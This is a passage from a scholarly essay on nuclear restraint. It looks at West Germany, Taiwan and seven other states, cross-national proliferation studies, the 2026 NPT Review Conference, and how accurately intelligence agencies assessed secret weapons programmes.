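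Only three of the nine countries are on Hymans's list: South Africa, which succeeded in building a bomb, and South Korea and Brazil, which did not. He leaves out Argentina because he concludes it never had a weapons project. His theory explains why a determined government may fail to build a bomb, but not why a government would choose not to try. The theory makes restraint in Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany more surprising, since they had the kind of institutions he expects to succeed. But if a project needs committed scientists, they should be able to seriously hinder it by refusing to take part.

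### The eighteen in West Germany

In 1955 Chancellor Adenauer set up a ministry for atomic affairs under Franz Josef Strauss, and leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, joined its advisory bodies. Over wine after meetings, Strauss let them see that he wanted West Germany to have its own nuclear weapons. When he became defence minister in October 1956, several of the physicists feared that the planned civilian reactor centre at Karlsruhe would also be used for weapons work.

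The German physicists first protested privately. On 19 November 1956 they wrote to Strauss and his successor at the atomic ministry that nuclear arms would endanger Germany and that none of the physicists would help make them. They asked for a binding assurance that their fears were groundless, and warned that they would speak out if the government meant to acquire or produce such weapons. Strauss met them in January 1957, shouted at them and threatened them with the treason law. He then said the government did not want weapons under national control, but Western Europe would need its own nuclear force because the Americans would leave one day. Some of the physicists thought they had done enough, while others wanted to go public.

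Adenauer settled their disagreement by accident. At a press conference, which Schwarz's *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen* (1989) dates to 4 April 1957, he called tactical nuclear weapons merely a further development of artillery. Weizsäcker drafted a reply, and on 12 April eighteen professors of physics and chemistry published it as the Göttingen declaration (text in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*). The signers explained that each tactical weapon has an effect similar to the Hiroshima bomb's. They argued that a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by voluntarily giving up nuclear weapons of every kind. They declared that they would not take part in making, testing or using them, but wanted to continue working on peaceful nuclear energy.

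With an election five months away, Adenauer wanted to end the dispute quickly. He met five of the scientists on 17 April, and they agreed on a joint statement in which the government said that it would not produce its own nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask German scientists for help. This largely repeated the promise of 1954. Some of the signers had already explained that nobody had asked them to build a bomb, and that they were thinking of the future.

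The government changed little else. In early May it secretly accepted an American proposal to equip NATO allies with nuclear delivery systems. On 10 May the Social Democrats challenged the policy in parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *209. Sitzung*, 1957). In September Adenauer won 50.2 percent of the vote (Lorenz, *Protest der Physiker*, 2011). By December West Germany had begun its secret project with France and Italy, which was ended by de Gaulle, not the physicists.

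Kollert (2000) argues that Adenauer and Strauss wanted West Germany to be able to produce nuclear weapons itself. If so, the declaration may have made a national programme harder to staff, which would have been a reason to work with the French. But two months before the declaration, Adenauer's government had already suggested producing weapons in France, and the 1954 promise had ruled out making them at home.

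Many commentators still credit the Göttingen Eighteen with West Germany's renunciation of the bomb. Lorenz suspects that anniversary tributes have created a myth. In his English summary, *Protest of the physicists*, he says that moral responsibility was only one of the signers' many motives, which also included science policy. Their interest in science policy helps explain why a protest against nuclear weapons included an appeal for nuclear energy, though it doesn't make their refusal insincere.

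### Wu Ta-you and the three plants

Wu Ta-you, a physicist who had been working in the United States, came to Taiwan in the early summer of 1967 to direct a science advisory committee for President Chiang Kai-shek. The defence ministry had already proposed the Hsinchu Program, which included a heavy-water reactor, a plant to make the heavy water and a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel. Wu wrote a report on the proposal that July and published it, with his account of what followed, in *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies* (1988).

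The ministry had asked for $12 million a year for twelve years:

12 × $12 million = $144 million

Taiwan's foreign exchange reserves were only a few tens of millions of dollars. Wu expected the final cost to exceed the estimate, because its figures came mostly from German manufacturers and nobody in Taiwan had the experience to notice what the manufacturers had left out. He recommended studying what India and Japan had actually spent.

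Wu was even more doubtful about the staff. The plan needed thousands of scientists and engineers. The ministry meant to train some of them at the contractors' plants and to send about 100 students abroad each year for two or three years. He thought this might be enough to operate plants Taiwan had bought, but not to develop nuclear technology independently. He compared this to the difference between piloting an aircraft and designing one.

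Wu also warned that a plutonium plant would make other countries suspect a weapons programme, especially as the same military institute, Chungshan, was working on rockets. Taiwan had no uranium of its own and could not risk alarming its suppliers. He advised building only the reactor at first, accepting international inspection, and putting a civilian committee in charge. The other two plants could follow after a three-year plan for science. In his report he therefore argued for delay and did not reject a plutonium plant on principle. In 1988 he added strategic objections, including that a bomb would make an attack on Taiwan more likely and that the island was too small to survive a nuclear strike.

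In August 1967 a senior official told Wu that Chiang had accepted every suggestion. Chiang put the civilian nuclear committee in charge of the work, but he also made the head of the Chungshan Institute's preparatory committee a member. In December he told Wu that about $30 million a year would go to science and technology, half of it to nuclear energy. That $15 million was more than the defence ministry had requested for the Hsinchu Program, but Wu did not know whether the cabinet ever provided the money. The government still bought the Canadian reactor and built the hot laboratory.

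People at Chungshan called Wu a traitor. The Institute for Science and International Security credits him with helping to stop one of Taiwan's most direct attempts at a bomb, but Wu regretted that "what I said had no impact on the actual development that followed". He was probably too modest, since Taiwan did not buy the three plants together and never finished a large separation plant. It is less clear how much of that was his doing, because Washington blocked the sale of a reprocessing plant in 1969 and might have blocked this one too.

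His doubts about staff also seem to have been well founded. William Thomas, political counsellor at the American embassy, sent a letter about the weapons work and enclosed an assessment, *GRC's Atomic Weapons Program*, which put a nuclear capability at least five years away. Thomas wrote that "we can all take comfort in the inefficiency of the program".

### What the agencies wanted

Most of the nine countries had experts on both sides.

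| Country | Agency or group | Role | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | FOA and AB Atomenergi | Both | FOA continued weapons studies as defensive research; AB Atomenergi chose reactors that suited a bomb, then would not pay for plants with little civilian use |
| Switzerland | Scherrer's study commission | Advocate of research | Looked for uranium abroad while under secret military instructions |
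| West Germany | Atomic ministry and its scientific advisers | Both | Strauss pressed for weapons in government; the advisers refused, first by letter and then in public |
| Australia | Atomic Energy Commission | Both | Baxter lobbied ministers; his scientists recommended a reactor that was poor for weapons plutonium |
| South Korea | Agency for Defense Development | Advocate, on the president's orders | Worked on a warhead and missiles |
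| Taiwan | Chungshan Institute and Wu's committee | Both | Chungshan proposed the plutonium plan; Wu advised the president against it |
| Argentina | Atomic energy commission | Advocate of the technology, not openly of a bomb | Built the enrichment plant and began a reprocessing plant |
| Brazil | Armed services' laboratories | Both | The air force drilled test shafts; the navy argued for submarines and against weapons |
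| South Africa | Atomic Energy Corporation and its predecessors | Advocate | Developed enrichment and "peaceful" explosives; officials later resisted disarmament in private |

Civilian nuclear work brought almost every country closer to being able to build a bomb, often without anyone asking for one. Agencies could request reactors, uranium or enrichment plants for electricity or national independence. Argentina's commission is the clearest example, since its managers may never have wanted a weapon.

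The same agencies resisted a weapons option when it threatened their other work or made it more expensive. This is why AB Atomenergi preferred American heavy water, despite the conditions attached. Taiwan's electricity company wanted American loans and a light-water reactor, and argued with Chungshan for about two years over which type of reactor the country should order. Chungshan and South Korea's defence agency had no electricity to sell, so commercial interest did not restrain them. The Brazilian navy was also a military body, but it had a submarine project to protect, so civilian status alone doesn't explain which agencies held back.

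### Refusing a government that has made up its mind

Wu's advice had more effect than the eighteen Germans' refusal to work on nuclear weapons. One reason is that the German government was committed to nuclear arms for its forces and had a solid majority. The Social Democrats agreed with much of what the physicists said, but they were in opposition. In Taiwan, the leaders had sent the plan to Wu without written comments because it was so technical. Some of Wu's colleagues also opposed it but kept quiet because they did not know what President Chiang wanted. Chiang had not yet committed himself, and Wu gave him practical reasons to wait.

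Sweden and Australia fit this explanation, because AB Atomenergi and Baxter's scientists were advising governments that were already divided. No scientist stopped the programmes in South Korea or South Africa, where the leaders had decided and the work was secret. Chang Hsien-yi helped to end Taiwan's second programme by informing a foreign government that could force Taiwan to stop.

These are only a few cases, and they probably miss the quieter forms of refusal, because a physicist who turns down a job or works slowly leaves little trace in an archive. Open refusal had a limited effect in West Germany, where it led Adenauer's government to repeat publicly that it would not make its own bomb. But on this evidence, scientists had the most influence while leaders were undecided or divided, whether the scientists wanted a bomb or opposed one. Shastri preferred diplomacy to a weapon, but Bhabha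 still won permission to start work.

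## What comparisons across many countries show

Each of the nine histories suggests its own main cause of restraint, and people who study a single country can usually find a cause that fits. Comparing countries tests these explanations more strictly, because a cause that seems decisive in one country may be absent in another that also chose not to build nuclear weapons.

The fairest comparison describes each state as it was shortly before it stopped. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) codes threats, relative power and allied protection this way. The economic column uses Solingen's distinction between leaders who seek growth through the world economy and those who reject it. This column is the roughest because most governments mixed the two approaches.

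| Country | Threat | Guarantee | Economic policy | Domestic opposition | Leader | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Soviet Union, steady | None formal; officers sensed American cover | Open | Strong, first in the governing party | Erlander, who changed his mind | 1959–68 |
| Switzerland | Soviet bloc, steady | None | Open | Lost two national votes | A cabinet of seven, increasingly doubtful | 1964–69 |
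| West Germany | Soviet bloc, steady | American, with troops | Open | Physicists and Social Democrats | Adenauer wanted an option; Brandt did not | 1958 (joint project), 1969 (NPT) |
| Australia | China, easing by 1972 | American | Mixed | Diplomats, then the Labor Party | Gorton for, Whitlam against | 1971–73 |
| South Korea | North Korea, high | American, in doubt | Export-led | None visible | Park, who wanted an option | 1976 |
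| Taiwan | China, high | American treaty, lost after 1979 | Export-led | A few advisers | Chiang Ching-kuo, then Lee | 1977, 1988 |
| Argentina | Little from Brazil | None | Liberalising from 1989 | Little | Alfonsín, then Menem | 1990–91 |
| Brazil | Little from Argentina | None | Liberalising from 1990 | The navy and the press | Sarney, then Collor | 1990–91 |
| South Africa | Fading from 1988 | None | Isolated, hoping to reopen | None, as the bombs were secret | De Klerk, against | 1989–91 |

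The threat had clearly eased beforehand in only two countries, Australia and South Africa. Argentina and Brazil already had little to fear from each other. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) prints this remark next to one from 1974 by Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, who said Pakistan would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if its conventional arms were adequate. Pakistan went on to build the bomb, so such statements need checking against what the government did. The admiral's is more believable because his navy did argue against weapons.

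The other five countries stopped while their main adversary was about as dangerous as before. Each of the nine supports one explanation and causes trouble for another:

| Country | Supports | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Domestic politics: the party split came first | The NPT as cause: it opened nine years after a party committee advised against work aimed at manufacture |
| Switzerland | Cost: ministers withheld the money in 1964 | Public opposition: voters had refused a ban |
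| West Germany | Dependence on an ally | The idea that protection removes the wish for a bomb |
| Australia | Leaders' beliefs: interest rose under Gorton | The idea that one determined leader is enough |
| South Korea | Pressure from a protector and suppliers | Economic openness: Park was promoting exports when he began |
| Taiwan | Pressure from a protector | The security model: China remained a threat |
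| Argentina | The lack of a deadly rival | Economic openness: secret enrichment began under market reformers |
| Brazil | Economic reform: Collor accepted inspections | The idea that restraint needs a protector |
| South Africa | A fading threat | The interests of nuclear agencies: de Klerk overruled them |

All nine countries ended up without the bomb, so these cases alone cannot show whether the same conditions were just as common among countries that built and kept it. Statistical studies are designed to test this by including the other countries.

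### What the large studies found

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set that separates exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. They used a hazard model to estimate the chance that a country takes a step in a given year if it has not already taken it, and multinomial logit to estimate how each factor changes the odds of a country being at one stage rather than another. They found that proliferation is strongly associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power security guarantee and weak integration in the world economy. South Africa, the only one of the nine countries that built a bomb, in the late 1970s had the industry, faced a threat, lacked a protector and was becoming isolated.

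According to Potter's *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (2010), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) found that NPT members were only slightly less likely than non-members to pursue weapons. They concluded that the treaty discourages weapons programmes but also spreads the technology for them, and that these effects largely offset each other. Kaplow and Robert Brown later found some support for this in IAEA aid projects since 1972. States that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. The aid may have tempted them, but a government that already wanted a bomb would also have had good reason to ask for such help.

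The political scientist Mark Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 proposed causes with three techniques:

- Extreme bounds analysis estimates the effect of a cause many times, alongside different combinations of other causes, to see whether the effect survives.
- Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and uses it to predict the rest.
- Random forests divide the data into groups again and again, which can reveal combinations of causes that simpler models miss.

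Most of the 31 did not explain the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions.

Part of the trouble is the number of cases. Researchers conventionally accept a result that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time. If none of the 31 causes had any real effect, testing each of them once would still produce some apparent successes:

31 × 0.05 = 1.55

Researchers have tested each explanation many times. Because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, reclassifying one or two countries can change a finding.

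*More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight 2023) accepts most of Bell's criticism and adds that many studies measure the wrong thing. They usually measure economic orientation by trade as a share of the economy. That share was still very low when Park turned South Korea towards world markets in 1964, so a data set would have classified his government as closed. The objection to this measure is right, but it also means that nobody has tested Solingen's own theory on all countries. The dates in Argentina and Brazil gave the theory only mixed support.

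Most models also treat the causes of proliferation as the same in 1955 and 2005. Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) tests this assumption by using models fitted to one period to predict others, and finds that the causes have shifted. A study that averages over the whole nuclear age may therefore not accurately describe either Sweden under Erlander or South Africa under de Klerk.

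### How latency can lead both ways

Mattiacci and Jones treat proliferation as a process that a state can reverse. Their multistate model separately estimates the chances of starting a programme, completing a bomb and giving up. They find that latency makes a state more likely to start a programme and to complete a bomb, but also more likely to give up. They argue that ending a weapons programme is easier for a government that keeps its enrichment plant, because it could restart later.

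An older style of study could miss this entirely. Suppose, with invented rates, that latent states are four times as likely to start a programme and four times as likely to stop one. Leaving aside states that finish a bomb, the share with a programme settles at the starting rate divided by the sum of both rates:

| | Start each year | Stop each year | Long-run share with a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
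| Latent states | 4% | 20% | 4 ÷ 24 = 17% |
| Other states | 1% | 5% | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% |

A researcher who only counted programmes would conclude that latency makes no difference.

West Germany, Argentina and Brazil fit the finding, since all three renounced the bomb and kept their nuclear industries. South Africa kept the uranium from its dismantled weapons. The United States, however, insisted that South Korea and Taiwan give up their latent capability. Latency may therefore help a government that has chosen to stop, but outside powers that have forced a government to stop will want it to give up that latency.

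### Rewards, threats and both together

Threats alone had a poor record in the nine cases. They did not stop South Africa in the 1970s, and Taiwan broke the promise it made under threat in 1977. South Korea suspended its project after receiving both threats and new promises of protection.

In *Delaying doomsday*, Mehta (2020) develops a general theory of how rewards and punishments work in combination. She argues that the United States can use both to persuade even very committed governments to give up their nuclear weapons programmes, and she criticises earlier theories for considering only one or the other. Her detailed cases are Iran and two countries that built the bomb, India and North Korea, so she does not choose only successes.

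Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, is more sceptical of coercion. Using data from 1945 to 2012, the study finds that lasting commitments to cooperate most effectively encourage states to give up their programmes, and that coercive policies carry the greatest risk of making things worse. The same three episodes also fit this finding, because only South Korea received a renewed commitment. Taiwan's final shutdown in 1988 fits neither study well, because Washington relied more on removing Taiwan's plants than on any new commitment.

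Coercion may also be more effective than it appears in the data. Governments usually threaten the states that seem most determined to build nuclear weapons, and those states would be the hardest to stop by any method.

### Did the NPT change what states wanted?

Maria Rost Rublee, a political scientist, argues that the treaty changed how governments valued nuclear weapons. According to Potter's summary of her studies of Japan and Egypt, the treaty changed what the elite thought of the bomb. It also led to commitments that gave officials and whole organisations budgets and the authority to carry them out. A later leader who wanted a bomb would therefore have to overcome part of his own government.

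Hymans objects that if the treaty had mattered so much, many more states should have built the bomb before it existed. Solingen finds that most of the governments she studied chose to stay non-nuclear before they ratified. The cases of Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany support this objection, since their most serious work had stalled or ended by 1964. South Korea does not fit the objection, because Park suspended his weapons project only after ratifying. But his case does not support Rublee's argument either, because joining the treaty evidently did not change what he wanted.

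One reply is that the norm is older than the treaty. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt find that the proportion of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960. They argue that states that became independent after the resolution saw being non-nuclear as part of good citizenship.

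Their measure is weak because dozens of poor states became independent in those years. If 15 of 100 states are working on a bomb and 50 more become independent, the share falls from 15 to 10 percent without any state ending its programme. In Müller and Schmidt's favour, some older states also began to end their programmes in that period. But even the Irish resolution came too late to explain Sweden's first postponement in 1956.

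Rublee's argument is strongest on domestic debates. McMahon deferred the Jervis Bay reactor partly because Australia had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South African diplomats used the prospect of joining the treaty to argue for disarmament. In both countries, one side used the treaty to support its position in a dispute that had started for other reasons, much as Sagan's domestic model predicts.

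Statistical evidence on whether the treaty reduces proliferation is divided. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that, of 13 studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Researchers also disagree about the stage at which it works. Philipp Bleek found that members were no less likely to start a programme but less likely to finish one. Mattiacci and Jones found that the wider non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up.

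Some of this confusion comes from different ways of dating a programme's end. Sweden's ended in 1959 if a programme requires official approval of research aimed at manufacture, and in 1968 if it lasts until the state signs the NPT. Using the later date makes the treaty appear to have ended a programme that had already lost most of its supporters.

A bigger difficulty is that governments choose whether to join the treaty. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied accessions from 1968 to 2000 and found that states joined sooner if they were safe or would have struggled to build a bomb. States with more to give up, such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, joined later. Members would therefore have built fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

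Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by comparing members with non-members that had been similarly likely to join. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, but warns that governments hide their interest in the bomb, so researchers cannot match countries on it.

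An invented case shows how hidden wishes could produce the same gap. Suppose that the treaty has no effect, and that governments which secretly want the bomb pursue it in 20 percent of years while the rest never do. If one in three non-members secretly wants it, and one in 20 members, the rates are:

Non-members: 1/3 × 20% = 6.7%

Members: 1/20 × 20% = 1%

To account for the treaty's apparent effect, a secret wish for nuclear weapons would have to be nearly seven times as common among non-members as among members, even after matching. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also suggest that only a large hidden difference could reverse their result. The treaty probably has some effect, but this method cannot measure how much.

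### The Review Conference of 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. The meeting that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without an agreed final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put his draft forward for adoption because there was no consensus.

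Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the conference's failure largely to a sentence that said Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear plants. Similar disputes had prevented agreement at the two previous conferences. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to text about the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied.

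These disputes are poor evidence of whether other members want the bomb. After the conference, Brazil and South Africa joined four other states in criticising the nuclear powers for being inflexible. Both had once worked on weapons technology, and they were now asking for more disarmament. The treaty also remains legally binding on its 191 parties. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* notes that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first fifty years. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the record on actual non-proliferation "impressive", although this does not establish how much of it the treaty caused.

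The conference could still weaken restraint over time. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. In Sagan's domestic model, that takes an argument away from opponents of the bomb in other countries. Using data from 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found in 2022 that members were more likely to pursue weapons when others had recently committed more violations. Violations may cluster for other reasons, such as a regional war that frightens several governments at once. But if violations do lead others to pursue weapons, the unresolved dispute over Iran's compliance is more dangerous than the lack of a final document.

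### Which causes were necessary, and which were enough

None of the causes in the first table was present in all nine countries, so none was necessary. The closest they come to a shared condition is that all but South Africa stopped before they had a plant that could supply enough fissile material for a bomb. An unfinished plant left time for colleagues to object, suppliers to withdraw or an election to change the government.

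Showing that a cause was sufficient also requires looking at the states that built the bomb. France built it as an ally of the United States, so an American guarantee was not sufficient. Nor was economic openness, since India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 while opening its economy. The best candidate is pressure from a protector combined with the loss of the plant needed to make bomb material. This combination appears to have been enough in South Korea in 1976 and in Taiwan in 1988, when both countries still faced a serious threat and neither had a strong domestic movement against the bomb. In South Africa, a new leader, F. W. de Klerk, was nearly enough, but only because the threat was fading and he was also ending the isolation that apartheid had caused.

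Signing the NPT usually confirmed a decision against nuclear weapons that a government had already made or was making for other reasons. Sweden and Switzerland both ended their weapons programs, although public opposition was strong in Sweden and weak in Switzerland. Public opposition may have made Sweden's decision harder to reverse without being necessary for it. International trade did not keep South Korea or Taiwan from starting weapons programs.

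In Sweden, Switzerland and Australia, no single cause was enough, and the order of events mattered. Solingen and Malnight complain that most statistical models just add up the effects of each cause. Such a model would not capture the importance of timing in Sweden, where the quarrel within the governing party mattered mainly because it lasted until cheap American uranium arrived.

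## Whether restraint depended on being found out

The United States could force South Korea and Taiwan to stop only because it had learned what they were doing. The test of whether restraint in the other seven countries also depended on discovery is whether each programme would still have stopped if no outsider had suspected that the work might lead to a weapon.

### Nine programmes with nobody watching

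| Country | How the decision came about | Would it have stopped unobserved? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | At home, largely in the open | Yes | A split in the governing party postponed the decision in 1956, and the long argument that followed was public. |
| Switzerland | At home, largely in the open | Yes | Ministers withheld the money in 1964, and the files contain no foreign threat that would explain it. |
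| Australia | At home, largely in the open | Probably | Baxter told the press where a nuclear industry could lead, and cost and an election ended the project. |
| South Korea | Forced after discovery | Probably not | Park gave up the French plant only after Washington had spent a year pressing him and his suppliers. |
| Taiwan | Forced after discovery | No | It stopped under American demands in 1977, secretly resumed, and stopped again in 1988. |
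| West Germany | Mixed | The joint project, yes; later restraint, unclear | De Gaulle cancelled the joint project, but Brandt and Bahr feared how their allies would react to a refusal to sign the NPT. |
| Argentina | Mixed | Probably | It announced its secret enrichment plant itself and later invited Brazil's president to see it. |
| Brazil | Mixed | Probably, with less confidence | The navy argued against weapons, but it took a newspaper to expose the air force's test shafts. |
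| South Africa | Mixed | Probably | The discovery of the Kalahari shafts did not stop the programme, and de Klerk disarmed in secret, though he knew inspectors would follow. |

South Korea is harder to judge than Taiwan. Park's bomb designers were making little progress, and he might have lost patience with them. But if nobody had suspected his purpose, France would probably have delivered the reprocessing plant, giving the project a source of plutonium. The allies needed no spies in West Germany, because Brandt feared a penalty for refusing to sign the NPT, and a refusal would have been public.

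If a programme would go undetected, p = 0 in the earlier rule, B < C + pS, and a government abstains only if the bomb is worth less to it than it costs. This was true of Sweden, Switzerland and Australia by the time they stopped. Park and Chiang Ching-kuo seem to have considered the option of a bomb worth its cost, and stopped only because of the penalty.

The rule also shows how a programme can start and then stop while the government wants the bomb just as much. Take the invented figures from before, with B = 100, C = 60 and S = 200:

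Before discovery, p = 0.1: 60 + (0.1 × 200) = 80, so the government builds

After discovery, p = 1: 60 + 200 = 260, so the government stops

By the time outsiders discover a programme, however, the government has already spent part of C and cannot get it back. If it has spent 40 of the 60, finishing the bomb costs only 20 more, and a penalty must exceed 80 to stop it. At the outset, a penalty of just over 40, if certain, would have been enough. Outsiders therefore have to find a programme early. Washington learned of South Korea's programme before the country had a plant.

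### How good the estimates were

How accurate American intelligence looks depends on what researchers count. Miller (2021) studied nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966, and found that nearly 80 percent of those he could test were correct. He counted an assessment as correct if it gave an event better than even odds and the event happened in the stated period, or if it gave worse than even odds and the event did not happen (*Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*). He left out about a fifth of the assessments because words such as "might" made them untestable.

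The accuracy of American estimates of nuclear proliferation rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960 and stayed above 80 percent in the following estimates. Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures. From 1960 to 1966, they were right in 84 percent of the 51 cases where they predicted proliferation, so the improvement can't be explained by the high score an analyst could get by always predicting that nobody would build a bomb. New satellites don't explain it either, because they concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved most for Japan and American allies in Europe.

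Most of those failures were false alarms. In the 1950s American analysts wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each. Miller may be too harsh in counting as a mistake the analysts' expectation that West Germany would seek its own bomb or a European one, since West Germany began a secret project with France and Italy in late 1957.

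These figures are weak evidence of how well Washington could find the hidden programmes of the 1970s and 1980s, because Miller's data include 20 assessments of West Germany and 13 of Sweden but only two of Taiwan and one of South Korea. He did score one later estimate, from 1974, and 89 percent of its testable judgments were correct.

Montgomery and Mount, however, found that American analysts made errors in both directions but tended to overestimate nuclear capability, according to Bollfrass in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on the same question, examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build a bomb and found overestimates much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. Montgomery presented similar research in London in 2010. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery counted overestimates in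 nine of 16 countries, including Libya and Iran. He thinks the main cause is that analysts' conclusions follow their government's existing policy.

Bollfrass found almost the opposite when he compared American, British and German estimates across the Cold War. He wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that well over 90 percent of British and American estimates were correct, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. West European agencies on the continent were wrong about half the time.

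Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Montgomery looked at countries thought to have sought the bomb, where analysts had to judge how fast a real or suspected programme was moving. A count of all estimates also includes many easier judgments about countries that were doing very little. The period matters too, since the false alarms in Miller's data cluster in the 1950s, while Bollfrass's ratio starts in the 1960s. None of these counts gives a value for p, the chance of catching a particular secret programme in time, but looking at individual programmes helps in estimating it.

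### India's test and Argentina's plant

Bollfrass's study compares what American, British and West German intelligence reported about India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. The two countries' nuclear programmes looked alike for years. Both governments rejected the NPT, took an interest in "peaceful" nuclear explosions and had a regional rival, but only India built an arsenal. He included only full assessments that an agency or a whole intelligence community had prepared for senior decision-makers. He scored each one against what historians now know, so the scores depend on his reading of the history.

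Analysts first overestimated how soon India would build a nuclear arsenal and then missed its first test. Days after China's first explosion in October 1964, American analysts put the odds that India would decide on nuclear weapons within a few years at better than even, and estimated that it could have about a dozen by 1970. India did not have such an arsenal for another two decades. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers at least six months' warning of a full-scale Indian test, but added that India could probably hide preparations for a mere demonstration. In August 1972 American analysts put the chance of a test in the next several years at roughly even and predicted that India would call it peaceful. They were right, but their attention then drifted, and no agency gave warning of the explosion in May 1974.

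Analysts were surprised partly because they believed India would keep its promises to foreign suppliers. Canada had provided the reactor for peaceful purposes, and analysts assumed India would not use its plutonium in an explosion, even though Indian officials had openly argued that a peaceful explosion would not break the agreement. The official American review also found that analysts had paid little attention to the few useful reports, and that each collecting agency had assumed another was responsible for getting better evidence. Later that year American analysts overcorrected, judging it more likely than not that India would build nuclear weapons.

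The three countries' intelligence agencies missed Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Construction began in 1978, and only about a dozen people in Argentina knew of the entire project. None of the agencies' assessments that Bollfrass found mentions the plant before Argentina announced it in November 1983. West German intelligence still left it out in July 1985, although West Germany had sold Argentina its first power reactor and knew the country's nuclear industry well.

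In November 1985 the CIA claimed that it had known about the plant since 1981, though it had not said so in its earlier assessments. A former Argentine official said that the American embassy's nuclear attaché asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images. By his account, the Argentines camouflaged everything and staged a false visit, and the attaché left without talking to anyone. The United States may therefore have seen the buildings without knowing what they were for, which could explain the CIA's earlier silence. The American documents that might settle the matter are still secret.

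British intelligence was right about Argentina's intentions, although it did not know about the plant that would have given it most reason to doubt its conclusion. In May 1979 it reported no evidence that the government meant to start a weapons programme, and most historians would still agree.

The analysts usually described existing facilities in India and Argentina accurately, apart from Pilcaniyeu, but had much more trouble judging what the two governments wanted. More information about intentions did not reliably improve their estimates. They sometimes exaggerated India's progress because they expected it to race China and later Pakistan, but Bollfrass found no such effect from Argentina's rivalry with Brazil.

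South Korea and Taiwan were easier to catch than Argentina, which built its enrichment plant at home, because they tried to buy whole plants from America's allies, who could be asked about the sales. But imports do not always help outsiders judge a programme. Bollfrass finds that estimates of programmes with many imports were usually less accurate, and Britain and the United States underestimated Pakistan's progress even though they were watching its chief buyer, A. Q. Khan. Purchases of parts from scattered private firms are much harder to trace than negotiations with the French government for a reprocessing plant.

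### What a false alarm costs

Overestimates matter to deterrence because a government has less reason to abstain if outsiders may punish it anyway. Let q be the chance that they penalise a state that is not building a bomb. By abstaining, that state still expects to lose qS, so it abstains only when

B < C + (p − q)S

With the earlier figures and p = 0.3:

| Chance of wrongful punishment, q | C + (p − q)S | Result when B = 100 |
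|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 + (0.3 × 200) = 120 | Abstains |
| 0.15 | 60 + (0.15 × 200) = 90 | Builds |

Detection is equally likely in both rows. The threat fails in the second row because abstaining no longer makes a state much safer. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after overestimating its weapons programmes, the kind of mistake q represents. For South Africa in the late 1970s, p − q was also close to zero, because most of its penalties were for apartheid.

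### Programmes that never began

The best argument that detection mattered concerns countries that never started a weapons programme. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work mainly as a threat. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions credible, and Washington began to use them regularly. He finds that sanctions since then have deterred other governments from starting programmes but have failed to halt those already under way.

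Looking only at the sanctions Washington imposed understates how well the threat of sanctions works, because of a selection effect. A government that depends on the United States for trade or protection has a lot to lose, so it stays away from the bomb and is never sanctioned. The governments that go ahead are mostly isolated ones that sanctions can hardly hurt. Suppose ten governments would like a bomb. Seven depend on the United States and drop the idea, while the other three start programmes, suffer sanctions and carry on. A study of only the imposed sanctions would count no successes in three cases, although the threat stopped seven of the ten governments.

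None of this works unless the seven expect that somebody might notice. In the rule, the chance of being caught must exceed (B − C)/S, and the bigger the penalty, the smaller that chance can be. If B − C is 40:

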